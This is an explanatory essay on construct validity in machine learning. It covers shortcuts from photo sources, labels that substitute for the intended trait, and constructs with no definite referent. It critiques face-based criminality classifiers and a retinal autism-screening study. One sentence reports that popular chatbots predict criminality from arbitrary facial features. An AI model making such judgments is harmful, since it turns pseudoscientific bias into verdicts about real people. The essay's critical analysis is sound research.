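# When a Model Predicts Its Labels Well but the Labels Name Nothing Definite

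## What high accuracy shows, and what it leaves open

In supervised machine learning, developers give a program many examples paired with answers, called labels, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it can produce the labels from the examples. Each label is a value recorded through some process, such as a police officer making an arrest, a patient filling in a questionnaire, or a paid rater choosing between two chatbot replies. The people who build or buy the model usually care about an underlying attribute, such as criminality, extraversion or helpfulness. Psychologists use the word "construct" for the attribute that a measurement is named after and meant to capture. A model can predict its labels very well even when the construct is undefined, absent from the data, or different from what the labels recorded.

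In an invented example, a team collects 10,000 photographs of faces, half labeled "positive" and half labeled "negative". By accident, one office took all the positive photographs with one camera, and another took all the negative ones with a different camera. The team shuffles the photographs, trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) on 9,000 of them, and tests it on the remaining 1,000, all of which the classifier labels correctly.

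Luck can't plausibly explain this result, because guessing by coin flip would get all 1,000 labels right with a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of 1,000. Memorization can't explain it either, because the test photographs were new. With no errors in 1,000 trials, the usual 95% bound puts the error rate on further photographs from this collection below about 0.3%. The inputs therefore predict the labels almost perfectly in this collection. The calculation doesn't depend on the photographs showing faces, or on what "positive" was supposed to mean.

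Shuffling doesn't prevent this, because the pairing between camera and label appears in both the training half and the test half. If a share *q* of all the photographs follow the pairing, a rule that ignores the face and reads only the camera will score *q* in training and about *q* in the test, allowing for sampling noise. That is 100% if the pairing is perfect and 90% if it holds nine times in ten. In an office that photographs everybody with the first camera, the same rule labels everybody positive, so if half of them are, it is right half the time. Other summary statistics can miss this problem too. The AUROC, common in medical work, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect). With a perfect pairing, the camera rule would have an AUROC of 1.0 in the test half.

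The camera is a source artifact, meaning it reflects how or where people collected the data and correlates with the label. Networks can pick it up. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They blacked out the central 95% of each picture to remove most of its content, then trained a simple classifier on the encoders' numbers to name the camera's manufacturer. With nine manufacturers, chance accuracy is 11.1%. Every encoder trained on captioned pictures scored above 20%, and some scored above 30%.

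Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, then deliberately created a close version of the two-camera example. They took ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, and recompressed the training pictures so that those in the same class tended to have the same JPEG setting, one of 22. The differences are largely invisible to people. As they tightened the pairing between class and setting, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same pairing. Accuracy on the original test pictures fell once the pairing was strong. When the pairing was perfect, the network's internal representations of two classes were almost completely mixed, and the pictures separated by compression setting instead. These conditions are extreme, and the association in the original ImageNet is weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). It can be much stronger in a small dataset whose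 positives and negatives come from two different places.

### Three faults, one score

What went wrong in the example depends on what "positive" was meant to mean.

Suppose the label means "wears glasses", and two people checked every picture. The construct is definite and the labels are right, but the model may have learned only to recognize which camera took the picture. Such a rule is called a shortcut. It works on the test data by using a feature other than the intended one, and fails when that feature no longer goes with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed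 between hospitals.

Suppose instead that "positive" means "has committed a burglary", and the label records an arrest for burglary. Committing a burglary is a definite act, but some burglars are never caught, and police arrest some innocent people. A model trained on this label learns to predict arrests, even if it ignores the camera entirely. We can call this fault the substituted label. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives two examples from systems in use. COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Several health-care models that pick patients for extra help predict the cost of a patient's care and treat it as the patient's need for care, although equally ill people cost less when they have poor access to doctors.

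Finally, suppose "positive" means "is an old soul", and the labels come from a fortune-teller. A construct's referent is the thing in the world that its name picks out, and a construct has no coherent referent when there is no principled rule for deciding which cases have it. There is no such rule for "old soul", so there is nothing for the labels to be right about, and better raters would not help.

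A label that names nothing definite is different from one whose definition is disputed. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct "essentially contested" when it has several theoretical understandings that may conflict, and fairness is their main example. Someone who wants to measure a contested construct can often pick one understanding, state it, and collect labels that fit. "Old soul" has no serious candidate definitions to pick from. Many constructs fall between these two cases, and it takes an argument to decide whether a definition describes the original construct or substitutes a different one.

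The word "shortcut" does not fit all three faults, because it assumes that the model was meant to learn a different rule. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their training data, shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and position in the frame each separate the two. All three rules pass a test on similar pictures. A simple network learned to use position. People call that a shortcut because they had shape in mind, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

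People agree on how to tell stars from moons, but they have no shared rule for identifying old souls. An old-soul classifier that relies on the camera is therefore not taking a shortcut around a correct rule. A critic who discovers this reliance and asks for a cleaner dataset wrongly assumes that removing the camera would leave an old-soul detector behind. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) makes a related complaint about physiognomy, the practice of inferring character or other inner traits from bodily appearance, chiefly the face. Researchers who build such systems tend to justify them by their high accuracy, while reformers tend to propose better-balanced training data. Sublime thinks the deeper problem is treating a correlation as a cause.

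### What evidence would tell them apart

Shortcuts are the easiest of the three to catch, because an experimenter can break the pairing without changing anything else. In the example, the team would photograph the same people with both cameras. Ramos and colleagues did this with 730 objects and scenes, photographing each from the same angle with a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. If the team can't take new photographs, it can test the model on an office that contributed no training data.

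Two easier checks need no new positives and negatives. A negative control is a version of the task in which the claimed signal should be absent, so a model that still succeeds must be using something else to predict the label. The team could photograph an empty chair in each office and see whether the classifier still sorts the pictures. A partial-input baseline is a model given too little of the input to do the task as described. Here it might be given a strip of background with no face in it. Geirhos and colleagues mention models that answered questions about a film without access to it.

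In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to name which of three huge web collections a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time on new pictures, against 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew several pretend collections at random from a single real one and repeated the exercise. These collections had no real differences, so the network could only memorize individual pictures, and that stopped working as they added more. The original 84.7% therefore came from real differences between the collections. Anyone who takes positives from one web source and negatives from another gives the model a strong way to predict the labels without using the construct they are supposed to measure.

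If a partial-input baseline succeeds, the labels can be predicted without the intended evidence, but the full model may still have used that evidence. If the baseline fails, this rules out a shortcut only in the part of the input that the experimenter thought to test.

None of this would catch a substituted label. The burglary model could pass every camera test because it does predict arrests, in new offices as well as old ones. Catching the substitution requires evidence from outside the dataset about how the label came about and whether it agrees with an independent measure of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach report that a team led by Ziad Obermeyer compared one health-care model's scores with patients' actual health. The team found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly ill, and that only 18% of the patients the model picked out for help were Black.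 COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that count arrests, but those tools are not independent measures, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security.

A missing referent is harder to detect, because labels can be consistent without naming anything definite. Reliability is the consistency of a measure across items, raters or occasions, whatever it measures. Low reliability is a warning. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teaching quality scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. High reliability is much weaker evidence than it looks, since the fortune-teller might give the same verdict on the same face every time. It is more useful to ask the people who made the labels for their rule, and then to give two competent judges every fact they want about a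 disputed case. If more facts bring the judges closer to agreement, there may be something definite to find. If they still disagree and cannot name any fact that would settle the case, the construct probably has no coherent referent, at least as it stands. Much of this work is conceptual and should come before training, because a team that skips it can spend months removing artifacts from a dataset whose labels refer to nothing definite.

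### Where these ideas come from

Psychologists faced this problem long before neural networks, because they wanted to test for things nobody can observe directly. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* reports that by the 1920s they described a test as valid for any criterion it could estimate accurately. This definition works when the criterion is beyond dispute, but it doesn't help when the criterion is a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is "rigid", which may be no better than the test.

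Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered tests for which no criterion is fully adequate. They defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in test performance. It gets its meaning from what they called a nomological network, the laws or rough regularities that tie it to other constructs and, at least in places, to things people can observe. Construct validity is then the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct.

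Their worked case concerns a made-up test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Does X measure proneness to anxiety? It might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. So Cronbach and Meehl imagine more results. X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness. This is convergent evidence: agreement with other measures of the same construct. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which speaks against ambition. This is discriminant evidence, a lack of agreement with measures of different constructs. (A few years later psychologists put both kinds into a single table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.)

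Cronbach and Meehl also thought that a test could fit its groups too well. A scale of attitudes toward the church ought to separate churchgoers from others, but only roughly, because some churchgoers are lukewarm. An intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren "would surely be suspect". By that standard, the perfect score in the camera example is a reason to worry if the construct is as untidy as a character trait.

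A construct that nobody can yet define well may still become well defined. The idea of temperature started with how hot things felt to the touch, which is a poor criterion. Thermometers agreed with touch only roughly, but they gave more regular results, and once physicists had a theory that explained why, touch was no longer the standard. Temperature became well defined because a growing body of laws connected it to other things. A high correlation with the original labels, in this case judgments by touch, would not have been enough on its own.

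Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, widened the idea. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that there is only one type of validity, construct validity, and that the other supposed types are kinds of evidence for it. He set out the same view in a much-cited handbook chapter of 1989. In a later restatement, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick insists that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. The article also names two ways for an interpretation to fail. A test may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it may let in variation that has nothing to do with the construct. One form of the second failure is "construct-irrelevant easiness", in which stray clues allow people to answer correctly without the ability in question. The camera is a clue of just this sort. (Some later theorists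 ask for more than Messick did: the attribute must exist and must cause the scores.)

Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition to machine learning. They observe that researchers in the field mostly check out-of-sample prediction and tend to treat a construct and its measurement as the same thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scrutiny to language-model benchmarks, with 29 experts reviewing 445 of them. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, "harmlessness" being a typical case. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. These percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed.

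*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' work. Reward models, which are trained on human or AI judgments to score outputs, raise the same issue. Developers use these scores to train models or select outputs. They commonly check reward models by pairwise accuracy, which also measures agreement with labels. It is the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the labeled winner higher.

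Some researchers also want to put a number on validity itself, as the title of *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests. Cronbach and Meehl thought that bounds were usually the best one could hope for. Say a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which its makers don't count as part of creativity. Squaring gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. These two respectable correlations still leave a wide range for that share, from 36% to 84%.

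Research on shortcuts developed separately. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained simple classifiers to play "Name That Dataset", the game that Liu and He later repeated, and found that the image collections of the day were easy to tell apart. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes how researchers now routinely use the game to measure dataset bias, including in 15 public collections of brain scans. Geirhos and colleagues grouped this work with other research under the name "shortcut learning" and pointed out that animal psychologists had already encountered the problem. In one laboratory, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of color, which they see poorly, but they were actually using the smell of the paint.

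Geirhos and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from such cases, which is that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. They also recommend testing models on data that differ systematically from the training data. One condition for a good test of this kind is that it has a well-defined intended solution. White noise differs from the photographs a network was trained on, but it fails this condition because no answer would be correct. Every dataset fails it for an old-soul classifier, so the standard remedy for shortcuts cannot be applied.

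### Whether prediction is enough

An instrumentalist will reply that most of this is beside the point, because a score that predicts something people want to know is useful whatever it "really" measures. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom Cronbach and Meehl quote, held this view, calling it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. The instrumentalist is sometimes right. An employer may care only whether a block test picks out good workers, not whether applicants can arrange blocks. Messick allows that if a job needs reading as well as knowledge of the subject, a knowledge test that also depends on reading is no worse at predicting success in that job.

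In the sweating-palms example, the claim that test X predicts palm sweating with a correlation of 0.50 involves no interpretation, so there is nothing to dispute. The claim that X measures anxiety needs more evidence. A score supported only by its predictive accuracy should be named after the label it predicts. COMPAS scores would then be described as the risk of a new arrest, the health-care models' scores as expected spending, and the old-soul classifier's output as a prediction of one fortune-teller's verdicts. Bean and colleagues make a similar distinction about a well-known mathematics benchmark, which they find generally valid for grade-school word problems but less clear as a test of logical reasoning.

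If prediction is all that matters, the instrumentalist loses nothing by renaming the score after what it predicts. But the change often does matter, because the old name persuaded people to use the score. A hospital manager who sees a list headed "expected spending" has a reason to ask which patients get less spent on them, a question that the heading "care needs" would not prompt.

Renaming does not fix a shortcut, and this is as much a problem for the instrumentalist as for anyone else. The camera rule predicts labels only while the two offices keep their cameras. Cronbach and Meehl add that people who use tests mostly need forecasts for situations in which nobody has tried the test. A counselor wants to know how a student will cope with a new kind of pressure, and a correlation with sweating after one psychology exam is little help unless something general, like anxiety, connects the two.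 Without such a connection, users have to check the predictor again whenever conditions change.

Accurately naming what a score measures does not make every use of it acceptable. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022) criticizes an algorithm that scored the trustworthiness of faces in portraits. The algorithm could be defended as capturing only how trustworthy people *look* to others, which is definite and which raters can label. The critics answer that it would still systematize a human prejudice about faces. They object to the use of the score, so their objection would stand even if the algorithm predicted the raters' impressions perfectly.

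## Criminality from face photographs

People have tried to read character from faces for thousands of years, and others have objected for nearly as long. Andrews, Smart and Birhane recount in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) that Babylonian diviners read facial features as omens of a person's future, and that Aristotle practiced and defended physiognomy. The physician Galen complained that physiognomists noted which bodies went with which temperaments but never explained why. In the 18th century the Swiss theologian Johann Caspar Lavater popularized the practice and taught that morally good people are handsome. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg replied in 1778 that a human life is far more complicated than the weather, which nobody could yet predict two days ahead.

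Cesare Lombroso, a 19th-century Italian doctor, applied physiognomy to crime. After studying the anatomy of hundreds of criminals, he argued that some people are born criminal and can be recognized by their jaw, forehead, eyes and ears. Critics eventually discredited this work because it lacked valid control groups, as Bowyer, King and colleagues note in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020). The idea still attracts attention. Sampson (2026) discussed it in *Born bad*, a column for the biometrics trade press, and Dolan (2026) reports in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* that popular chatbots use such features to predict how likely someone is to commit a crime.

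The machine-learning studies do have a control group, but its photographs come from somewhere else.

### Two studies and their photographs

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, reprint their original study behind a reply to its critics. They had collected 1,856 ID-style photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or scars. A program gathered the 1,126 "non-criminal" pictures from the web. The 730 "criminal" pictures came from the police: 330 were published pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement. (The study's counts of violent and non-violent offenders add up to 771, not 730.)

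Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face, removed the color, evened out the tones and trained four kinds of classifier. The best was a convolutional neural network, a standard design for images. It labeled 89.51% of the pictures correctly in cross-validation, where each picture is used once for testing, and its AUROC was 0.954. Labeling every picture non-criminal would have been correct 60.7% of the time. Wu and Zhang concluded that they had established "the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

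A second study, by Hashemi and Hall, reported 97% accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues examined its data. The "criminals" were 5,000 mugshots of arrested people from an archive at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The "non-criminals" were 5,000 faces from five other datasets. The pictures given to the network were all gray, frontal and 128 pixels square, but the originals were very different.

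| | Labeled "criminal" | Labeled "non-criminal" |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One NIST archive | Five other datasets |
| In front of the camera | A printed photograph | A live person |
| Camera | One model | Various |
| Original file format | PNG, which keeps every detail | JPG, which discards some |
| Original color | Grayscale | Color, later converted to grayscale |

Every row of the table matches the labels perfectly, as the two cameras did in the invented example. Resizing the pictures doesn't reliably remove the traces. Hashemi and Hall noticed that the sources differed but thought this might have "slightly contributed" to the result. Bowyer and colleagues think the network used only the differences between sources. The data can't be used to tell which of them is right, because the two labels never share a source. It was up to Hashemi and Hall to provide pictures that separated label from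 source.

Hashemi and Hall later withdrew the paper, but for a different reason. Their *Retraction Note* (2020) explains that they had not sought their ethics committee's approval for research on human biometric data. It doesn't mention the photographs' sources.

### The smile, and Wu and Zhang's reply

Wu and Zhang's pictures were more alike than Hashemi and Hall's, so the objection to them needs more detail. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study written for a university course, starts with how people choose photographs. Pictures on company websites are meant to make a good impression, unlike those on official IDs. The choice of photograph also affects how well people judge strangers. According to Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, people who guessed strangers' wealth were right about 57% of the time with dating-site photographs,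 but only 51.5% with photographs taken under standardized conditions.

Wu and Zhang also reported which measurements best separated their two groups. On their normalized scales, the "criminals" had upper lips about 20% more curved, an angle from the nose tip to the corners of the mouth about 23% smaller, and inner eye corners about 6% closer together. (Their text swaps the first two percentages, as their table of averages shows.) Calling Bullshit points out that a smile spreads the corners of the mouth and straightens the upper lip. If the men on the websites were smiling faintly and the men in the police pictures were not, that would explain the first two differences, but not the third. The critics had only six sample pictures and some composite faces to examine, so the smile was a good hypothesis but not a demonstrated cause.

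Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling and sadness, but not for subtler differences, such as whether a face looked relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites of non-criminals, only somewhat more relaxed faces. The classifier would still have a shortcut, but it would be a relaxed expression instead of a smile. Men may well look more relaxed in front of a company's photographer than in front of a government camera, and that difference would be due to the occasion.

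They also pointed to checks in the original study that critics had ignored. In one, they randomly relabeled the same photographs and retrained the classifiers, and average accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence against overfitting, in which a model memorizes chance features of its training examples. Andrews and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that nobody can control for overfitting with fewer than 2,000 images. But randomizing the labels also breaks their connection with the source of the photographs, so a classifier that detected only the source would fail in the same way. A more useful negative control would have compared two groups of law-abiding men, one with government ID photographs and the other with pictures from company websites.

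In another check, they added enough visual noise to mask the traces of particular cameras. The network's accuracy dropped to 76.88%, still well above 60.7%. Classifiers that received only the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, scored between 79% and 84%. These results make it unlikely that camera traces explain everything, but they don't rule out smiling as an explanation, because a smile moves the landmarks. The classifiers were also more than 83% consistent across four casual photographs of each of ten students. This is evidence that they were reliable, but it doesn't show what they were detecting.

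In their reply, Wu and Zhang made two larger concessions. They had no data on the men's social and economic status, and they guessed that accuracy would fall if they could control for it. They also called it "a serious oversight" to have taken court convictions at face value. They said their only motive was to find out whether machines could acquire human first impressions of faces. But their labels came from the police, and a study of first impressions needs labels from the people who form those impressions.

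To make their claim plausible, they had cited the psychologist Alexander Todorov, who models what an average viewer would say about a face. Todorov rejects the inference from such impressions to real character. *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, which he wrote with Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, traces the history of physiognomy and argues that models said to predict criminality from faces are deeply flawed.

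Wu and Zhang also accused journalists of ignoring base rates. They took 0.36% as China's crime rate and assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a flagged man is a criminal:

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%

The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason not to use the classifier on the public, a use Wu and Zhang say they oppose. But it applies only if the 89% and the 7% would hold outside their collection, which the critics dispute. If they did hold, a flagged man would be about twelve times as likely as average to be a criminal, which would be an astonishing discovery. If the network mostly detects where a photograph came from, nobody knows what either rate would be among men who all have the same kind of ID card.

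### A third set of faces

Bowyer and colleagues ran a small experiment to show how easily a classifier can get such a score. They took 1,721 frontal faces from the NIST mugshot archive and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a research dataset, and labeled the first group "criminal" and the second "non-criminal". They then reduced each picture to counts of how many edges run in each direction in each small patch. They trained a support vector machine, an older and much simpler classifier than a neural network, on 60% of the pictures. It labeled 95.86% of the remaining pictures correctly.

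Next they gave the same classifier 689 faces from FERET, a third dataset. They expected almost none of these people to have a conviction, but the classifier labeled 63% of them criminal.

The FERET faces come from a third source, which breaks the pairing between archive and label. A detector of criminals should classify nearly all of them as innocent, while a detector of the archive can only classify each picture by whether it looks more like a NIST scan or a picture from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The exact figure of 63% has no special meaning, and another dataset could have given 5% or 95%.

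For the same reason, a bad classifier can pass a test on a single third source. If the new pictures had looked like those in Labeled Faces in the Wild, the classifier would have labeled nearly all of them non-criminal and seemed to be right. A stricter test would use a new source that includes people with and without convictions, so that a classifier could not score well by giving every picture the same label. The experiment also doesn't prove that Hashemi and Hall's network relied on the same cues, because it used a different model trained on partly different data. It does show that a crude method can reach accuracy close to theirs and still fail when the source changes. Bowyer and colleagues note that none of the papers claiming to find criminality in faces had tested a classifier on pictures from a new source.

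Human judges have made the same mistake. An earlier study at Cornell University found that people could sometimes tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, but the criminals' photographs were mugshots and the others were of students on campus.

### Five photographs of one person

Bowyer and colleagues also argue that cleaner data wouldn't rescue the project, because nobody can say what the correct labels would be. They imagine five photographs of the same person:

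- A: the person has never thought of committing a crime.
- B: the person has had an idea for a perfect crime and is certain to carry it out.
- C: the person has committed the crime, and nobody has caught them.
- D: the person is serving a sentence.
- E: the person has been released.

If all five photographs show a criminal, then criminality must be present from the start and visible in the face, as Lombroso believed. If only the photographs from B onward do, then forming an intention must change the face. Starting at C implies that the act changes it, and starting at D implies that the conviction does, which raises the question of whether release changes it back. Bowyer and colleagues find none of these answers credible.

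The law also varies from place to place and changes over time. Their example is marijuana, which American federal law banned when they wrote, even though about fifteen states had decriminalized recreational use. Whether a user counted as a criminal could depend on which law the developer chose, or on whether the photograph was taken before or after a vote changed the law.

The best reply is that "has been convicted of a crime here" is a definite event. Courts record it, and it easily separates photographs A, B and C from D and E. A defender of this label doesn't have to believe that a verdict changes anyone's face. Bowyer and colleagues are too strict in treating each way of labeling the pictures as a theory about what changes a face. Becoming a grandparent doesn't change a face, but a classifier could pick out grandparents better than chance because they tend to be older. Convictions might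 likewise correlate with age, poverty, injuries or drug use, some of which can show in a photograph.

This reply works, but it gives up most of the original claim, which was that the classifier detects a kind of person. The classifier now estimates how often people who look a certain way have been convicted by the courts of one place in one period. If the face is the same in C and D, the classifier must be wrong about one of them. In C, where the offender is still at large, the "correct" answer is now "non-criminal", even though the police would want to find this person.

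The conviction label also reflects whatever influences the courts. Calling Bullshit cites evidence that unattractive defendants are more likely to be found guilty, and suggests that the algorithm might be learning who is convictable. A later Cornell study, described by Bowyer and colleagues, took all its photographs from one source and found that people could guess convictions slightly better than chance. Faces may therefore carry a weak signal of conviction, though the study also concluded that things other than the face probably drove many of the judgments. IPS News' *Algorithms associating appearance with criminality have a dark past* complains that Wu and Zhang, even when they admitted their oversight about convictions, seemed to regard it mainly as a sampling problem, in which the data omit the criminals who got away. If faces reveal conviction, the problem goes beyond sampling, because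 even a complete record of convictions would show only what courts decided.

Neither study labeled its photographs by criminality. Wu and Zhang described their criminals as convicted, but 330 of them were wanted suspects. The other study used mugshots from a NIST archive. A mugshot records an arrest, and Bowyer and colleagues found none of the words "criminal", "convicted" or "guilty" in the archive's documentation. Nobody had checked whether the "non-criminals" in either study had criminal records.

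*A photograph of your face could hide clues of an early death* (McRae, 2026) reports on a system trained on nearly 28,000 hospital photographs that ranks patients by their imminent risk of dying. Such a system could learn a shortcut, for instance from the ward in the background. But its developers can say what a correct answer would be, because everyone agrees on who has died, and why a photograph might help, because serious illness alters faces. The label "conviction here" meets the first of these conditions. Criminality, by contrast, as an inner trait that a face might display, meets neither, because there is no agreed rule for deciding who has it.

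### What better data could settle

Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals and conferences reject any paper that claims to predict labels from images if the images with different labels come from entirely different sources. This rule would have excluded both criminality studies. It would also have excluded research on a dataset for detecting kinship, in which the photographs of each parent and child were cropped from the same original picture. A program that compared only the colors of the two crops did better than several published methods.

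The rule is necessary because such a dataset alone provides no way to separate the label from the source. To satisfy it, an author only needs to add test pictures whose labels can't be predicted from their source.

Satisfying the rule proves little, however. It covers only a perfect match, so an author could satisfy it by adding a few innocent people from the police archive, and a classifier that recognized the archive would still score nearly as well as before. Pictures from one source can also differ systematically, for example if a police department photographs people with long records at a different station. The rule also doesn't protect against a substituted label. A study that compared convicted with acquitted defendants, all photographed by the same officer on the same day of the process, would pass, but its classifier could still learn only what sways a court.

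Bowyer and colleagues suggest two better designs for researchers who reject their conceptual argument. One uses pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. The other pairs someone who has a record with the most similar-looking person without one in the same group photograph, perhaps of a sports team or a band. In either design, a classifier guessing at random would pick the person with the record half the time.

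A group photograph uses the same camera, lighting and file format for everyone and captures them at the same moment, but their expressions, clothing and social backgrounds can still differ. Identical twins share their genes, their age and usually their upbringing, but their pictures would also have to come from the same source. If, as Lombroso held, inherited makeup shaped both the face and a tendency to crime, identical twins should mostly share both, and a classifier would find little difference between them. If it could still tell which twin had a criminal record, that would point to something that happened after birth, such as a hard life or a prison sentence. Comparing twins is therefore a good test of whether faces carry any trace of a criminal record, but a positive result would do little to support Lombroso's theory.

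Even with good pairs, results can be misleading if researchers keep adjusting a model until it does well on the test pictures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend that someone else keep those pictures hidden and limit how many times each team may submit a model.

### Accuracy as confirmation

Wu and Zhang expected machine learning to refute physiognomy. They reasoned that if faces reveal character, criminals and non-criminals should be among the easiest groups to tell apart, so low accuracy would count against physiognomy. When their classifier's accuracy was high, they took it as support. Andrews and colleagues find that researchers in a series of recent studies, including work on sexual orientation and personality, also treat a classifier's accuracy as confirmation of a theory about why faces and traits go together.

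This step is flawed because a result supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first. Suppose a score near 90% had a 95% chance if faces reveal criminality, and the same chance if only the sources of the photographs differ. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the score should not change anyone's relative confidence in the two explanations. The FERET test is more informative because the explanations predict different results for it.

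A pattern that holds up on new pictures may come from the world or from the way people collected, processed and labeled the data. Andrews and colleagues accept that the classifiers found real patterns, but several causal explanations can usually fit a pattern of either kind, and researchers have to rule out the alternatives before they choose one. Many instead describe their methods as free of human bias. Wu and Zhang, for example, wrote that a classifier has no emotions and no prejudices, though the labels theirs learned to predict came from police and courts. Andrews and colleagues compare this attitude to that of Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, who advocated gathering facts without any theory that might prejudice the observer.

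They also argue that only evidence of a biological mechanism could support the claim that faces and criminal behavior share a biological cause. That seems the right standard for Lombroso's theory, since poverty, injury and the habits of judges would remain possible explanations even if the photographs were perfectly matched. Someone who claims only to predict convictions in one place would not need a mechanism, but would need photographs from a common source, a verified court record for everyone in them, and new tests whenever the courts or the population changed.

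## Autism from retinal photographs and from scraped pictures of children

Autism, unlike criminality, has criteria for deciding whether the label is right. Clinicians diagnose it by comparing a person's behavior with the criteria in *DSM-5*, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which cover difficulties with social communication and restricted or repetitive behavior. Specialists are scarce and assessments take a long time, so researchers have looked for a quicker test that uses photographs. A Korean team used pictures of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from children with a clinical diagnosis. Dozens of other teams used pictures of children's faces that a retired engineer had downloaded from the internet, and nobody knows which of those children are autistic.

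### A perfect score in Seoul

In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) had reason to look for signs of autism in the retina. The retina grows out of the embryonic brain, and earlier studies had found that one layer of its nerve fibers tends to be thinner in autistic people. The team collected 1,890 photographs, one per eye, from 958 children and adolescents at Severance Hospital in Seoul, half of them autistic and half with typical development. Both groups had an average age of 7.8 years and the same proportion of boys, so neither age nor sex can explain the result.

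Kim and colleagues trained neural networks on 85% of the participants and tested them on the other 15%, about 144 people, keeping photographs of each person's two eyes in the same set. The average AUROC over ten models was 1.00. Sensitivity (the share of autistic participants identified) and specificity (the share of other participants correctly classified as not autistic) were also 1.00. The result held when the team changed the proportions of the split or used only four-year-olds. A screening questionnaire that caregivers fill in about toddlers has a sensitivity of about 0.83 and a specificity of about 0.94.

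The psychiatry department recruited the autistic participants between April and October 2022, while the pictures labelled "typical" came from the eye department's records for December 2007 to February 2023. Most of these older pictures had panels at the top and bottom giving details such as age, sex and examination date. A network could have learned to associate the panels with the label "typical", so Kim and colleagues had to crop a tenth of the image from each end. But the panels suggest that the two groups' pictures differed at least in the software or export settings used, and such differences can leave traces that cropping doesn't remove.

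The children's eyes may have differed too, because a child in an eye department's records had presumably gone there for a reason. Kim and colleagues excluded eye diseases that can affect the retina, such as glaucoma, but ordinary short sight can also change how the back of the eye looks. If short sight was more common in the archive, a network could have used a real feature of the eyes that was unrelated to autism.

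As in the two-camera example, the perfect score is a reason for suspicion. Suppose clinicians get 2% of diagnoses wrong. A model that detected autism correctly would then disagree with about three labels in each test set of 144, so it would score below 100%. But a model could match every label, including the wrong ones, if it detected which department supplied the picture. Kim and colleagues may have had cleaner labels than most, since they excluded people with several other conditions, but they report no autism test scores for the control group, which could include a few undiagnosed autistic children.

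### Severe and milder autism

Kim and colleagues also trained models to separate autistic children with severe symptoms from those with milder ones. Both groups came from the same source, so the models couldn't use differences between sources to predict the label. The team measured severity with the ADOS-2, in which a trained professional observes and assesses the child, and the SRS-2, a questionnaire that a caregiver typically completes.

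| Task | Source of the pictures | Photographs | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic or typical | Psychiatry recruits and eye-department records | 1,890 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) |
| Severe or milder, by ADOS-2 | Psychiatry recruits only | 305 | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |
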